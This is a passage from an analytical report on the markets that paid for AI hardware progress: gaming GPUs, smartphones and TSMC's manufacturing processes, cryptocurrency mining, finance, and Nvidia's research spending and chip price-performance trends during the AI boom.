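Prices then rose quickly. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the cheapest available card of each model in ten countries and found that prices rose 35% in the three months to October. The entry-level RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in the United States in one month, though it rose much less in most other countries. The RTX 5090, the most powerful gaming card, has a list price of $1,999, but UNIAN's *Геймери залишаться без ПК*, a Ukrainian report on the same survey, says the cheapest one in the United States cost $9,400 in October, up from $6,890 in September. By 1 December, one was listed at about $6,200, still three times the list price,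 according to Faisal's *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (2026).

TweakTown notes that people also buy gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 to run AI models on their own computers, so the cards' prices no longer depend only on demand from gamers.

Nvidia is also reportedly making fewer gaming chips. Leon (2026), in *PC Gamers Face Another Price Squeeze as NVIDIA Slashes Gaming GPU Supply*, describes a cut of 20–30% from November 2026 to January 2027 and cites industry sources who say Nvidia is using the wafers for data-centre chips instead. The figure comes from a Chinese distributors' forum. Faisal adds that Nvidia has not confirmed it and that it might apply only to China. For an earlier reported cut in 2026, Leon gives a figure of 15–20%, while UA.NEWS's *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards* (2026) gives 30–40%.

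Nvidia's next generation of gaming cards may also be late. According to Leon, the company had planned to start mass production by late 2027, but shortages could delay this, and other leaks point to a release in 2028. If so, AI demand is slowing progress in the gaming market, which once paid for the chips AI uses.

### Whether gaming still advances AI hardware

Gaming's financial contribution is now small. Nvidia's research budget in fiscal 2026 was $18.5 billion, more than its gaming revenue. Technical ideas also increasingly move from AI to games. Nvidia's annual review (NVIDIA, 2026) describes graphics software that calculates some pixels and uses a neural network to predict the rest. Gaming cards need tensor cores for this, so games now use circuits that Nvidia first developed for AI.

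Gaming cards probably still help AI by giving people a way to learn. A student who writes CUDA programs on a gaming card can later use the same skills on a data-centre GPU, which helps Nvidia keep its customers. But the benefit depends on students being able to afford a card, and high prices and short supply make that harder. The Toronto researchers bought two of the fastest gaming cards for about $1,000, while in late 2026 a single RTX 5090 cost more than $5,000.

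Gamers could become important to Nvidia again if AI companies sharply cut their orders. Nvidia's gaming revenue of $16 billion a year is more than three times its total revenue in fiscal 2016, when it was already developing its first chips with AI hardware. Gaming revenue could pay for new GPU designs on that earlier scale, but not for a research budget close to today's.

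## What smartphones, cryptocurrency mining and finance contributed

Gamers paid for much of Nvidia's design work, but Nvidia also needed someone to manufacture its chips. From about 2014 to 2020, phone buyers contributed more than any other customers to the cost of new manufacturing processes.

### How phones paid for new processes

A new process starts out with many defects, and a single defect can ruin a chip. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that work is

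yield = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose a new process has 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 cm² then works 61% of the time, but an accelerator of 8 cm² works only 2% of the time. Once engineers have cut the defects to 0.1, the yields are 90% and 45%. The real gap is smaller, because designers can often switch off the faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest. Still, a phone maker can use a new process well before it suits a large accelerator. Phone makers also have a strong reason to do so, since smaller transistors use less power and a phone has a small battery.

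Apple introduced its first self-designed phone processor in 2010. Samsung manufactured it, but Samsung also sold phones, so Apple looked for another supplier. According to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Intel turned Apple down because it thought the order volume would not make up for the low margin. TSMC accepted, and in 2013 it committed $10 billion to factories for its 20-nanometre process, mostly because of the orders Apple had promised. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later said that he had bet the company but had not thought he would lose.

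Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple has since bought more than half of the early output of each new process, and almost all of it in some cases. A new iPhone comes out every autumn, and by the early 2020s TSMC knew Apple's orders about three years ahead. SemiAnalysis reported in an older article that TSMC built the capacity Apple asked for without demanding payment in advance. TSMC borrowed to build the 20-nanometre factories. At that stage, therefore, Apple mainly gave TSMC confidence that the chips would sell, which is the incentive part of the market-size effect, and the cash came later.

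Huawei, another phone maker, provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, before American export controls ended those sales. TSMC (2020) mentioned new 5G phones first when it explained the demand for its 5-nanometre process.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs followed the phones, with a growing delay.

| TSMC process | First Apple chip | First Nvidia data-centre GPU | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
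| 16 nm | A9, September 2015 | P100, April 2016 | 7 months |
| 7 nm | A12, September 2018 | A100, May 2020 | 20 months |
| 5 nm | A14, autumn 2020 | H100, autumn 2022 | 2 years |
| 3 nm | A17 Pro, September 2023 | Rubin, 2026 | Almost 3 years |

During these gaps, TSMC improved its yields on phone chips, so the process had fewer defects by the time Nvidia used it. Smaller accelerators could use a new process sooner. AMD's MI60, less than half the size of the A100, used the 7-nanometre process only two months after Apple did.

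It is harder to say how much slower progress would have been without phones. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that TSMC could not have kept up its pace of research without the roughly 200 million iPhones sold each year. They also think TSMC would probably be far less dominant if Intel had taken Apple's orders. But the same phone buyers would then have paid for Intel's processes, and Nvidia might have become Intel's customer. Apple's choice helped decide which manufacturer led the industry, but the pace of progress depended on the size of the whole phone market.

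TSMC's revenue from 2014 to 2020 came to about $230 billion. If phones brought in half of it and TSMC spent 8% of revenue on research, phone buyers paid for roughly $9 billion of manufacturing research over those seven years. TSMC now spends almost that much on research in one year.

Apple also paid for InFO, a kind of packaging that TSMC introduced in iPhones in 2016 and that stacks memory on top of the processor. InFO probably gave TSMC experience with packaging in large volumes. But AI accelerators use a different method, CoWoS, which places the memory beside the processor and which TSMC was already using for programmable chips in 2012. Phone buyers did not pay for CoWoS, which AI companies now find scarce. The claim by Kundojjala and colleagues that InFO created the industry that now packages AI accelerators therefore seems too strong.

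### How AI took over from phones

TSMC breaks down its revenue by what its customers' chips are used for. The percentages below come from its annual reports for 2019 and 2025 and, for the latest quarter, from Toyo Keizai (2026).

| Period | Total revenue | Smartphones | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $34.6 billion | $17.0 billion (49%) | $10.4 billion (30%) |
| 2025 | $122 billion | $35 billion (29%) | $71 billion (58%) |
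| July to September 2026 | $46.7 billion | $9.8 billion (21%) | $31.8 billion (68%) |

TSMC's phone business has kept growing, though much more slowly than its AI business. Phones now bring in more revenue in a quarter than the whole company did in an average quarter of 2019.

High-performance computing includes processors for PCs, tablets, game consoles and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so Apple's laptop chips count towards it. TSMC put AI accelerators alone at a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025.

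Figures for individual customers show the same change. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* reports that Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 12% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. A Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum puts TSMC's revenue from its second-largest customer, which must be Apple, at NT$645 billion, or about 17% of the total. Kundojjala and colleagues had estimated 20%, so their other figures for Apple may also be a little high.

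The 2-nanometre process was the first in more than a decade that Apple did not introduce. AMD began increasing production of a 2-nanometre server processor in May 2026 (AMD, 2026), and in July it launched the MI455X, an AI accelerator with 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre parts. Apple's first 2-nanometre chips came in August and September, according to TrendForce's *Inside iPhone 18 Pro and Duo* (2026). The change is smaller than the launch order suggests, because Apple must have been producing millions of phone chips for months before September. Kundojjala and colleagues expected Apple to take 48% of 2-nanometre output (counting a related process, A16), so phone sales still pay for much of the early production.

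TSMC now also designs some processes mainly for data centres. A16, for example, delivers power through the back of the chip, which helps large, hot processors. Kundojjala and colleagues expect phones to skip A16, but they think Apple will return as the main early customer for A14, taking about two thirds of the output. If that forecast is right, AI companies will still rely on phone buyers to share the cost of a new process.

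The memory shortage that hit gamers is also making phones more expensive. TrendForce reports that the price of a 12-gigabyte phone memory module rose from $30 in early 2025 to as much as $70 in early 2026. Apple raised the starting price of the iPhone 18 Pro by $100. TSMC expected phone sales to fall in 2026 for the same reason.

### Bitcoin as a sudden rise in demand

Bitcoin is the closest thing the chip industry has had to a natural experiment. Its price rose from $0.08 in July 2010 to $1,242 in November 2013, for reasons unrelated to progress in chips. People will pay more for mining hardware when the price of Bitcoin is higher, so demand for that hardware grew from almost nothing.

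Bitcoin miners compete to add new transactions to a public record. A miner puts a trial number into a block of data and runs the block through a fixed formula called SHA-256 twice. The result is a hash, which looks like a random number. If the hash is below a target, the miner wins newly created bitcoins. Otherwise, the miner tries again. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks to keep the average time between wins at ten minutes.

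Faster mining hardware produces no extra bitcoins. As Taylor (2017) explains, miners were sharing about 1,800 new bitcoins a day in 2017, and a machine's share shrank whenever others bought better ones. At the average rate of growth up to then, a machine's earnings in bitcoins halved about every 11 weeks, so it made 57% of its lifetime earnings in its first three months. Miners would pay a great deal to get a better chip early, even though they gained nothing as a group once everyone had it.

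The table shows how the energy needed for a trillion hashes has changed. It uses Taylor's figures up to 2016, Intel's power rating for the first processor, and Bitmain's specification for the 2022 machine. The last figure comes from *Bitcoin mining hardware* on the trade site MiningBoard.

| Hardware | Year | Joules per trillion hashes | Improvement on previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-core desktop processor | 2011 | 3,900,000 | – |
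| AMD gaming GPU | 2012 | 300,000 | 13× |
| Programmable chips (FPGAs) | 2011–2012 | 45,000 | 7× |
| First custom chip, 130 nm | 2013 | 7,600 | 6× |
| Custom chip, 55 nm | 2013 | 800 | 9× |
| Custom chip, 16 nm | 2016 | 98 | 8× |
| Custom chip, 5 nm | 2022 | 21.5 | 5× |
| Newest custom chip | 2026 | 9 | 2× |

The gain from GPUs depends on which chips one compares. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, puts it at about 6×. FPGAs, or field-programmable gate arrays, are chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after buying them. (MiningBoard itself claims an improvement of 827,000× since 2013, but its figure for 2013 is a thousand times too high. The true figure is about 827×.)

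Demand for cryptocurrency mining hardware led to custom chips quickly. Software for mining on GPUs appeared in autumn 2010, and custom chips were running by early 2013. The companies that made them were tiny. ASICMiner, which three people founded in China in July 2012, raised about $160,000 by selling shares online and had a working chip within six months. Butterfly Labs in Kansas took more than $250,000 in orders on the first day, half of what it needed for the masks used to print the circuits. Its customers did badly, because the chip used several times more power than planned and the company took almost a year to deliver the machines.

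### How miners used up the gains

Cryptocurrency miners cut the energy per hash about 500-fold by switching from desktop processors to the first custom chips, but they could make that switch only once. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) separated the effects of transistors and chip design and showed that most of the later progress came from smaller transistors.

One study used data on about 2,600 processors and GPUs to estimate how much faster chips should become from more and better transistors alone, then compared this with the actual gains in mining chips. From late 2012 to mid-2016, the speed of custom mining chips per unit of area rose 510-fold. Better transistors explain a 307-fold rise, and better design explains only the remaining factor of about 1.7, none of which came in the last two years of that period.

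Miners could improve their transistors so fast because they started far behind. ASICMiner used a 130-nanometre process, which was more than ten years old and cheap. By mid-2015 miners had reached 16 nanometres, one of the newest processes available. They had covered about 14 years of the chip industry's progress in two and a half years, and other customers had already paid for nearly all of it. Once they caught up, they had to wait for new processes like everyone else. Energy per hash fell 77-fold between 2013 and 2016, but only 11-fold in the next ten years, an efficiency gain of about 27% a year. Neumueller notes that gains have slowed further since 2020.

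Bitcoin chip designers ran out of improvements so quickly because the SHA-256 algorithm never changes. It consists of 64 rounds of simple steps, and each round needs the result of the one before, so engineers have few ways to rearrange it. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found only one improvement to the algorithm, of about 20%. AI chip designers have more options because researchers can change the neural network to suit the chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that better design had improved the performance of FPGAs running image-recognition networks by up to 6×, though they expected those gains to level off as the field matured. Gaming GPUs were more like Bitcoin chips. Their frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold over several generations, but better design accounted for at most a 1.6× improvement.

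The method probably understates the value of design in AI chips, because it counts any gain from having more transistors as progress in transistors, even if engineers had to work hard to put them all to use. Still, its results are a good reason not to expect a tenfold gain like the one from tensor cores every few years.

### Why little carried over to AI

A mining chip cannot run a neural network. It adds, rotates and compares 32-bit numbers and needs almost no memory, whereas an AI accelerator mostly multiplies and needs a lot of it. Miners therefore contributed to AI hardware mainly as customers of the same factories. TSMC said mining brought in $350–400 million in the third quarter of 2017, about 4–5% of its revenue. Phones brought in roughly ten times as much.

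Mining chips suit very new processes because they are small and repeat the same circuit many times. A Chinese mining-chip company was reportedly the first customer for Samsung's 3-nanometre process in 2022. iClarified (2026) lists Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, among the companies expected to use TSMC's 2-nanometre process in 2027.

Some engineers also tried to transfer methods from mining to AI. Bitmain used its mining profits to develop an AI chip, which it released in 2017 without much success. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization* (2018) applied a method for designing the chip, server and building together to both Bitcoin and deep learning. Taylor also expected other companies to run custom chips much as mining centres did. Mining may have shown that custom chips could be profitable, but the AI industry did not need that example, since Google started on its TPU for its own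 reasons in 2013, when custom mining chips had only just appeared.

### Ethereum and the demand for GPUs

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency launched in 2015, had a closer connection to AI hardware because mining it required fast memory, which many AI programs also need. Its designers wanted people to mine with ordinary computers, so they chose a formula that depends on memory. Each attempt reads 64 random pieces of 128 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes, from a file of several gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 3080 gaming card can read 760 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 93 million attempts a second, and miners got close to that. Custom chips could not do much better without faster memory.

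Jon Peddie Research, a market analyst, estimated that cryptocurrency miners bought about 700,000 gaming cards in the first quarter of 2021, for $500 million. This demand could have paid for better memory, but it was too unreliable for Nvidia to plan around. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, shops were left with unsold cards, and Nvidia's gaming revenue fell from $1.8 billion to $950 million in one quarter. In 2021 Nvidia limited the mining speed of new gaming cards to keep them available for gamers. It also sold separate mining cards, which brought in about $550 million in fiscal 2022, or 2% of its revenue, but these used chips it had already designed.

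On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system without mining, and its miners' demand for graphics cards disappeared overnight. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell from $3.6 billion in the quarter ending in April to $1.6 billion in the quarter ending in October, though the end of the pandemic boom in PC sales explains part of the fall.

This collapse provides limited evidence on whether cash or expected sales determine research spending. Nvidia's profit fell by more than half in fiscal 2023, yet it raised its research spending by 39%, to $7.3 billion. Its data-centre business was growing and it evidently expected more growth, so expected sales seem to have mattered more than that year's profit. But Nvidia also had more than $10 billion in cash and short-term investments, and a company with less might have had to cut its research.

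Mining left behind people and buildings that AI companies could use. CoreWeave started as an Ethereum miner in 2017, moved into renting out GPUs and became one of the largest AI cloud companies. Several Bitcoin miners have converted their sites to AI data centres because they already had large grid connections. These changes gave AI companies more computing power sooner, but they did not improve the chips.

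### What trading firms buy

Financial firms buy two very different kinds of hardware. The fastest traders, who compete to react first when a price changes, send orders from FPGAs because a program on an ordinary processor takes too long. In 2023 AMD released the Alveo UL3524, an FPGA card designed for this market. In a public test, a system using the card sent an order 13.9 nanoseconds after receiving a price, which is the time light takes to travel about four metres.

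Finance has changed chip design, but in a way that does little for AI. AMD designed new circuits for traders that move data on and off the chip with less delay. AI accelerators get their efficiency from processing large batches of numbers together, and a microsecond's delay hardly matters to someone waiting for a chatbot, though it is some 70 times as long as the whole trade. The fastest traders have also paid for quicker network cards, which may have helped the makers of data-centre networks a little.

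Banks and funds also buy the same GPUs as AI companies. A bank can price a complicated contract by simulating many possible futures and averaging the results. Simulating 100,000 paths of 250 trading days each takes 25 million steps, but a GPU can run many paths at once because, like the pixels in a game, they don't depend on one another. JPMorgan was doing such calculations on Nvidia GPUs by 2011. Many of these calculations use 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia has since been cutting back in favour of AI.

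More recently, trading firms have trained neural networks to predict prices. XTX Markets in London says it has more than 25,000 GPUs for research. If 20 firms each had that many, replaced them every five years and paid $35,000 per GPU, they would spend $3.5 billion a year. Jane Street, one of the largest trading firms, had $20.5 billion in trading revenue in 2024. If the whole industry took in five times as much and spent 5% of it on chips, it would spend about $5 billion a year. These rough estimates are only 2–3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026. They leave out the large banks, but their assumptions about trading firms are generous.

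There is little sign that this demand changed GPU design. Finance added customers who would pay full price, and some of them bought early. The most important was probably High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using AI. By about 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, it had built a cluster of roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. In 2023 its co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, founded the AI company DeepSeek with High-Flyer's money and hardware.

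High-Flyer's engineers built the cluster from a cheaper version of the A100 without Nvidia's fastest links, and wrote software to make up for the slower connections. They reported performance close to that of Nvidia's own servers for about half the cost, which improved price-performance without a better chip. DeepSeek has since had some influence on chips too. In August 2025 it said it had chosen a number format for its newest model to suit upcoming Chinese accelerators. Trading profits thus affected AI hardware indirectly, by funding an AI company rather than through traders' own chip requirements.

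### Four conditions

These histories suggest four conditions for an outside market to speed up AI hardware. The market has to be large and stay large long enough for firms to plan around it. Its customers have to pay extra for performance. Their programs should use arithmetic similar to AI's, and their chips should come from the same factories as AI chips.

Thompson and Spanuth compare the split between kinds of chips to the history of electric motors. In the 1910s, Hamilton-Beach sold a single motor that people could attach to several household appliances. Later each appliance got its own motor, so blender sales today don't help pay for better fan motors. Unlike those motors, different kinds of chips still benefit from shared factories.

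| Market | Large and lasting | Pays for performance | Similar arithmetic | Same factories | Main benefit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | GPUs and the skills to program them |
| Smartphones | Yes, the largest | Yes, especially for low power use | Partly | Yes | New manufacturing processes |
| Bitcoin mining | Partly | Yes, but mainly to beat other miners | No | Yes | Some revenue for foundries |
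| Ethereum mining | No | Yes | Partly (fast memory) | Yes | Cash for Nvidia, and future cloud companies |
| Finance: fast trading | No | Yes, almost without limit | No | Yes | Very little |
| Finance: GPU clusters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extra customers, and DeepSeek |

The scores are judgments, and a handful of cases can't prove a rule drawn from them. But smartphones show that a market can contribute without meeting every condition. Phone processors have little in common with AI accelerators, yet phone sales paid to develop the transistors that accelerators use. Similar arithmetic matters for chip design, while shared factories matter for manufacturing. Every market in the table shares factories with AI, so sharing them explains none of the differences between the markets, and size explains more. Traders will pay more for speed than any gamer, but there are too few of them to fund a new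 generation of GPUs or a new manufacturing process.

### Which consumer market could come next

Cars meet the third condition, since driver-assistance systems run neural networks, but they are too small a market so far. They brought in 4% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $83 a year for each of the roughly 90 million vehicles the world makes. To match the revenue from phones, each vehicle would need more than $400 of TSMC's chips. Carmakers are also slow to adopt new processes because they need proof of reliability. TSMC's most advanced process for cars, released at the end of 2025, is a version of the 3-nanometre technology that phones had been using since 2023. Cars can therefore help pay for older factories but are unlikely to pay for the first production of a new process.

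Robots need fast neural networks even more than cars do, and chipmakers are preparing for a robot market. AMD announced a set of tools for robot developers alongside its new accelerators in *AAI 2026* (2026). The market is still very small, however. Nvidia's most powerful robot computer costs about $3,000, so the company would have to sell more than five million a year to match its gaming revenue. By most counts, fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots were sold in 2025.

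AI on phones and laptops is the most promising candidate, because those markets are already large and already use the newest processes. Their hardware needs are also becoming more like a data centre's. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model normally has to read nearly all of its weights from memory. A model with eight billion 4-bit weights takes up 4 gigabytes, so a phone that reads 100 gigabytes a second can produce at most 25 tokens a second. Memory speed sets this limit, so faster arithmetic wouldn't raise it. TrendForce reports that the iPhone 18 Pro's processor has 50% more memory bandwidth than the previous one, and that its graphics processor is up to twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which data-centre accelerators also use.

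Data centres have begun to use memory designed for phones. AMD plans to use it in Verano, a server processor for AI work, because it saves power. If people wanted phones with much faster memory, some of the resulting research would help AI servers too.

It is unclear whether smartphone buyers will pay for better AI models on their devices. A phone with an internet connection can use a far larger model in a data centre, so many buyers have little reason to do so. Privacy, speed and offline use might persuade some of them. High memory prices are an obstacle for now, and Apple's $1,999 folding phone reportedly has just 12 gigabytes of memory, less than some of its rivals.

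## What the AI boom since 2023 shows

In constant dollars, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales estimates. Demand from gamers and phone buyers never raised the chip industry's sales so suddenly, so the boom is a chance to see how research budgets and chips respond to a jump in demand. But better chips also helped produce the AI models that people now want to use, which makes the effect of demand hard to isolate.

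### What chip companies spend on research

Nvidia received most of the new money. The table combines *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* with the July 2026 quarter from NVIDIA (2026) and the company's earlier figure for research spending in fiscal 2023.

| Period | Revenue | Research spending | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $27.0 billion | $7.3 billion | 27% |
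| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $8.7 billion | 14% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $12.9 billion | 10% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.1 billion | 7% |

NVIDIA's revenue rose eightfold in three years, but its research spending rose only 2.5-fold. The gap was still widening in the quarter to October 2026, when NVIDIA reported 103% more revenue than a year earlier and 57% higher operating expenses, which are mostly research.

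A likely reason for this is that design is largely a fixed cost and Nvidia can hire engineers only so fast. In fiscal 2025 its research spending rose 49%, but its workforce grew only 22%, from about 29,600 to 36,000. Some of the extra money presumably went on higher pay, test chips and computers. Lack of cash was not the reason, since Nvidia returned $41.1 billion to shareholders in fiscal 2026, more than twice what it spent on research.

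The research figures also leave out research that Nvidia buys from others. In fiscal 2026 it paid $13 billion to Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Adding that payment would raise research spending to 15% of revenue. But Groq had already done much of the research, so the payment encourages new research mainly by giving other start-ups hope of a similar deal.

Other chip companies had a much smaller boom. The next table uses their annual accounts for the fiscal years closest to 2022 and 2025. TSMC's research figure for 2022 comes from Stock Alarm's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*.

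| Company | Growth in revenue, 2022–2025 | Growth in research | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.0× | 2.5× | $7.3 billion to $18.5 billion |
| AMD | 1.5× | 1.6× | $5.0 billion to $8.1 billion |
| TSMC | 1.7× | 1.5× | NT$163 billion to NT$246 billion |
| ASML | 1.5× | 1.4× | €3.3 billion to €4.7 billion |
| Micron | 1.2× | 1.2× | $3.1 billion to $3.8 billion |

The four companies other than Nvidia increased their combined research spending by about 48%, almost as much as their sales, which grew by about 52%. Across all five companies, research spending rose about 6% for every 10% rise in sales. If that ratio held for a permanent doubling of sales, and research returns were 5, chips would eventually become about nine times as good.

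Two other suppliers are harder to include. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPU, roughly doubled its research spending to $11 billion between fiscal 2023 and 2025, mostly because it bought the software company VMware. SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, spent about 5 trillion won on research in both 2022 and 2024, although its revenue grew by almost half.

Research spending grew no faster during the boom than before it, at least up to 2025. TSMC's grew 15% a year both from 2016 to 2022 and from 2022 to 2025. The five companies' combined spending grew 22% a year in the first period and 21% in the second, though AMD's purchase of Xilinx, another chip designer, slightly inflates the first figure. Research spending was already growing quickly before the boom because sales to phone makers, gamers and cloud companies were growing quickly.

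TSMC's research spending may have grown faster since. Its operating expenses, about 70% of which are research, were a third higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. ASML's research spending shows less sign of speeding up. It rose 9% in 2025, according to heise online, while sales grew 15.6%, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. ASML (2026) expected research costs of about €1.2 billion for the first quarter of 2026, hardly more than the quarterly average for 2025.

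Companies have put far more of the new money into expanding chip production than into research. TSMC planned up to $64 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, about eight times its 2025 research budget. It was working on about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to 张's Chinese news report, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

### How fast AI chips have improved

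Epoch AI measures price-performance each quarter by dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold by their total price. This measure grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years.

Price-performance grew very unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on Nvidia's H100, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. A dollar bought 23% more computing power in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% more in 2025 than in 2024.

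American export controls explain a little of this pattern. Nvidia sold Chinese customers a slower chip, the H20, which provided less than a third as much computing power per dollar as the H100 in 2025. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of all spending in early 2025, which lowered the average computing power per dollar by about 9%. Those sales had stopped by the end of the year, so the average rose even without improvements in the chips.

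From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, price-performance rose 2.5-fold and quarterly spending on chips rose 16-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore rose about 40-fold, mostly because buyers spent more.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cover a much longer period, studying all 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. Launch prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit.

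### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Yearly growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's "Huang's law" | 138% | Peak speed with the least precise numbers each chip supports, 2016–2024 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, speed | 62% | Peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs |
| Epoch AI, sales-weighted | 49% | Computing power per dollar, 2023–2025 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, price-performance | 41% | 16-bit speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs |
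| Baily and colleagues | 32% | 32-bit speed per dollar, including gaming cards |
| Earlier Epoch AI studies | 30% | 16-bit speed per dollar of about 170 chips from many makers |

The first two rows leave out price, which accounts for much of the gap between them and the others. Epoch AI's 49% is adjusted for inflation and falls to 45% without that adjustment. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, so their 41% is best compared with the 45%. Those two figures are close, given the wide confidence interval.

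The lower estimates mostly come from including different chips and circuits. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues found that the cost of computing fell by 24% a year, or 32% more speed per dollar. They included laptop and gaming GPUs and left out tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI computation. The earlier Epoch AI studies gave rarely used chips the same weight as popular ones and fitted separate trends with and without tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single trend, because adding tensor cores leaves less space on a chip for ordinary cores. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers GPUs that developers used to train large models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. It counts only 32-bit speed, so it leaves out the gains from switching to less precise numbers.

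Nvidia claims far larger gains for its newest products than any of these estimates show. It says Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, delivers up to 50 times the performance of the H100's generation on AI agents, at up to 35 times lower cost. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 provides only 2.3 times as much peak computing power per dollar as the H100.

Both can be right, because Nvidia compares whole systems running a particular program. Its newer systems connect 72 GPUs with fast links, use less precise numbers and run improved software. "Up to" also means that the figure comes from the most favourable setting. For example, if users want very fast replies, an old system may serve only a few people at once, which makes its cost per reply very high. The ratio describes what some customers gain by upgrading, but it isn't a growth rate for chips.

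### Where the gains came from

Huang's law describes a roughly thousandfold gain between the P100 of 2016 and the B200 of 2024, from 19 trillion operations a second to 20,000 trillion. This gain is the product of factors that can be roughly estimated from the chips' published specifications.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4× |
| Skipping zeros, when the data contain enough of them | 2× |
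| Two pieces of silicon, or dies, instead of one | 2× |
| Larger dies | 1.3× |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 5× |
| Tensor cores, other design changes and higher clock speed | About 10× |

Smaller transistors contributed much less than the total gain, and about as much as the first two rows would have if skipping zeros had given only half the gain it did. The split is rough because extra transistors speed up a chip only if engineers find ways to use them.

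Since 2022, AI hardware progress has come from different sources. The H100 and B200 both use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, mostly because it has two dies and so twice as much silicon. Each die is only about 1.25 times as fast as the H100's. Price-performance still improved, because Nvidia charged much less than twice as much for the B200. Adding a second die was cheap because dies are a small part of the B200's cost.

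The GB300 followed in 2025, and its gain in computing power per dollar depends on 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the GB300's Blackwell Ultra chip is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, because Nvidia gave it extra 4-bit circuits. Epoch AI measures computing power as speed multiplied by the number of bits, and it appears to use the 4-bit speed for this chip. On that basis, the GB300 gives a third more computing power per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200. With 8-bit numbers, it would give about 15% less than the GB200. Companies can often run a finished model with 4-bit numbers, but training usually needs more precision in at least some of the calculations, so the GB300's advantage is smaller there.

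Only some of these gains can continue:

- **Less precise numbers** have almost run out. After 4 bits there are only two more halvings, to 2 bits and 1 bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the trend can continue, since accuracy falls and converting numbers to fewer bits takes extra work.
- **Skipping zeros** was a one-off doubling, and it helps only when at least two of every four numbers are zero.
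- **More dies** can still add speed. Individual dies can't grow much because lithography machines can expose only a limited area at once, but manufacturers can join more of them together. Each needs its own memory, packaging and power, so this will raise speed more than price-performance. The fastest GPU already draws 1,100 watts, compared with 171 in 2007.
- **Specialised circuits** have taken over space that once went to 64-bit arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra has very little 64-bit hardware left to replace.
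- **Smaller transistors** are the most dependable source, but each new process now helps less. TSMC's next processes also depend on harder changes, such as A16's back-side power supply. Nvidia does have some progress in reserve, because its data-centre GPUs have yet to use the 2-nanometre process.

Memory speed per dollar grew by only about 8% a year across all Nvidia data-centre GPUs. High-bandwidth memory more than doubled the top memory speed when Nvidia adopted it in 2016, but it made the GPUs more expensive, so speed per dollar rose much less.

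### How profits and memory costs reduce the gain

The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, in 16-bit arithmetic. But in Epoch AI's data for 2023, it provided only about 27% more computing power per dollar, which implies that it cost about 2.5 times as much.

Higher profit margins were part of the reason. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% in fiscal 2022 to 75% in fiscal 2025. A product sells for 2.9 times its production cost at a 65% margin and four times at 75%. For a given production cost, that increase raises the price by 40% and lowers price-performance by almost 30%.

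Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's fastest GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic in 2017, but that AMD's was 12% faster by 2025. Nvidia's market share and margin held up, although a rival this strong might have forced prices down. The researchers attribute much of this to CUDA and its software libraries, which work with more programs than AMD's equivalent and are more efficient. Customers who switch to AMD have to rewrite and test their software, and persuading them to do so takes AMD longer than matching Nvidia's chip.

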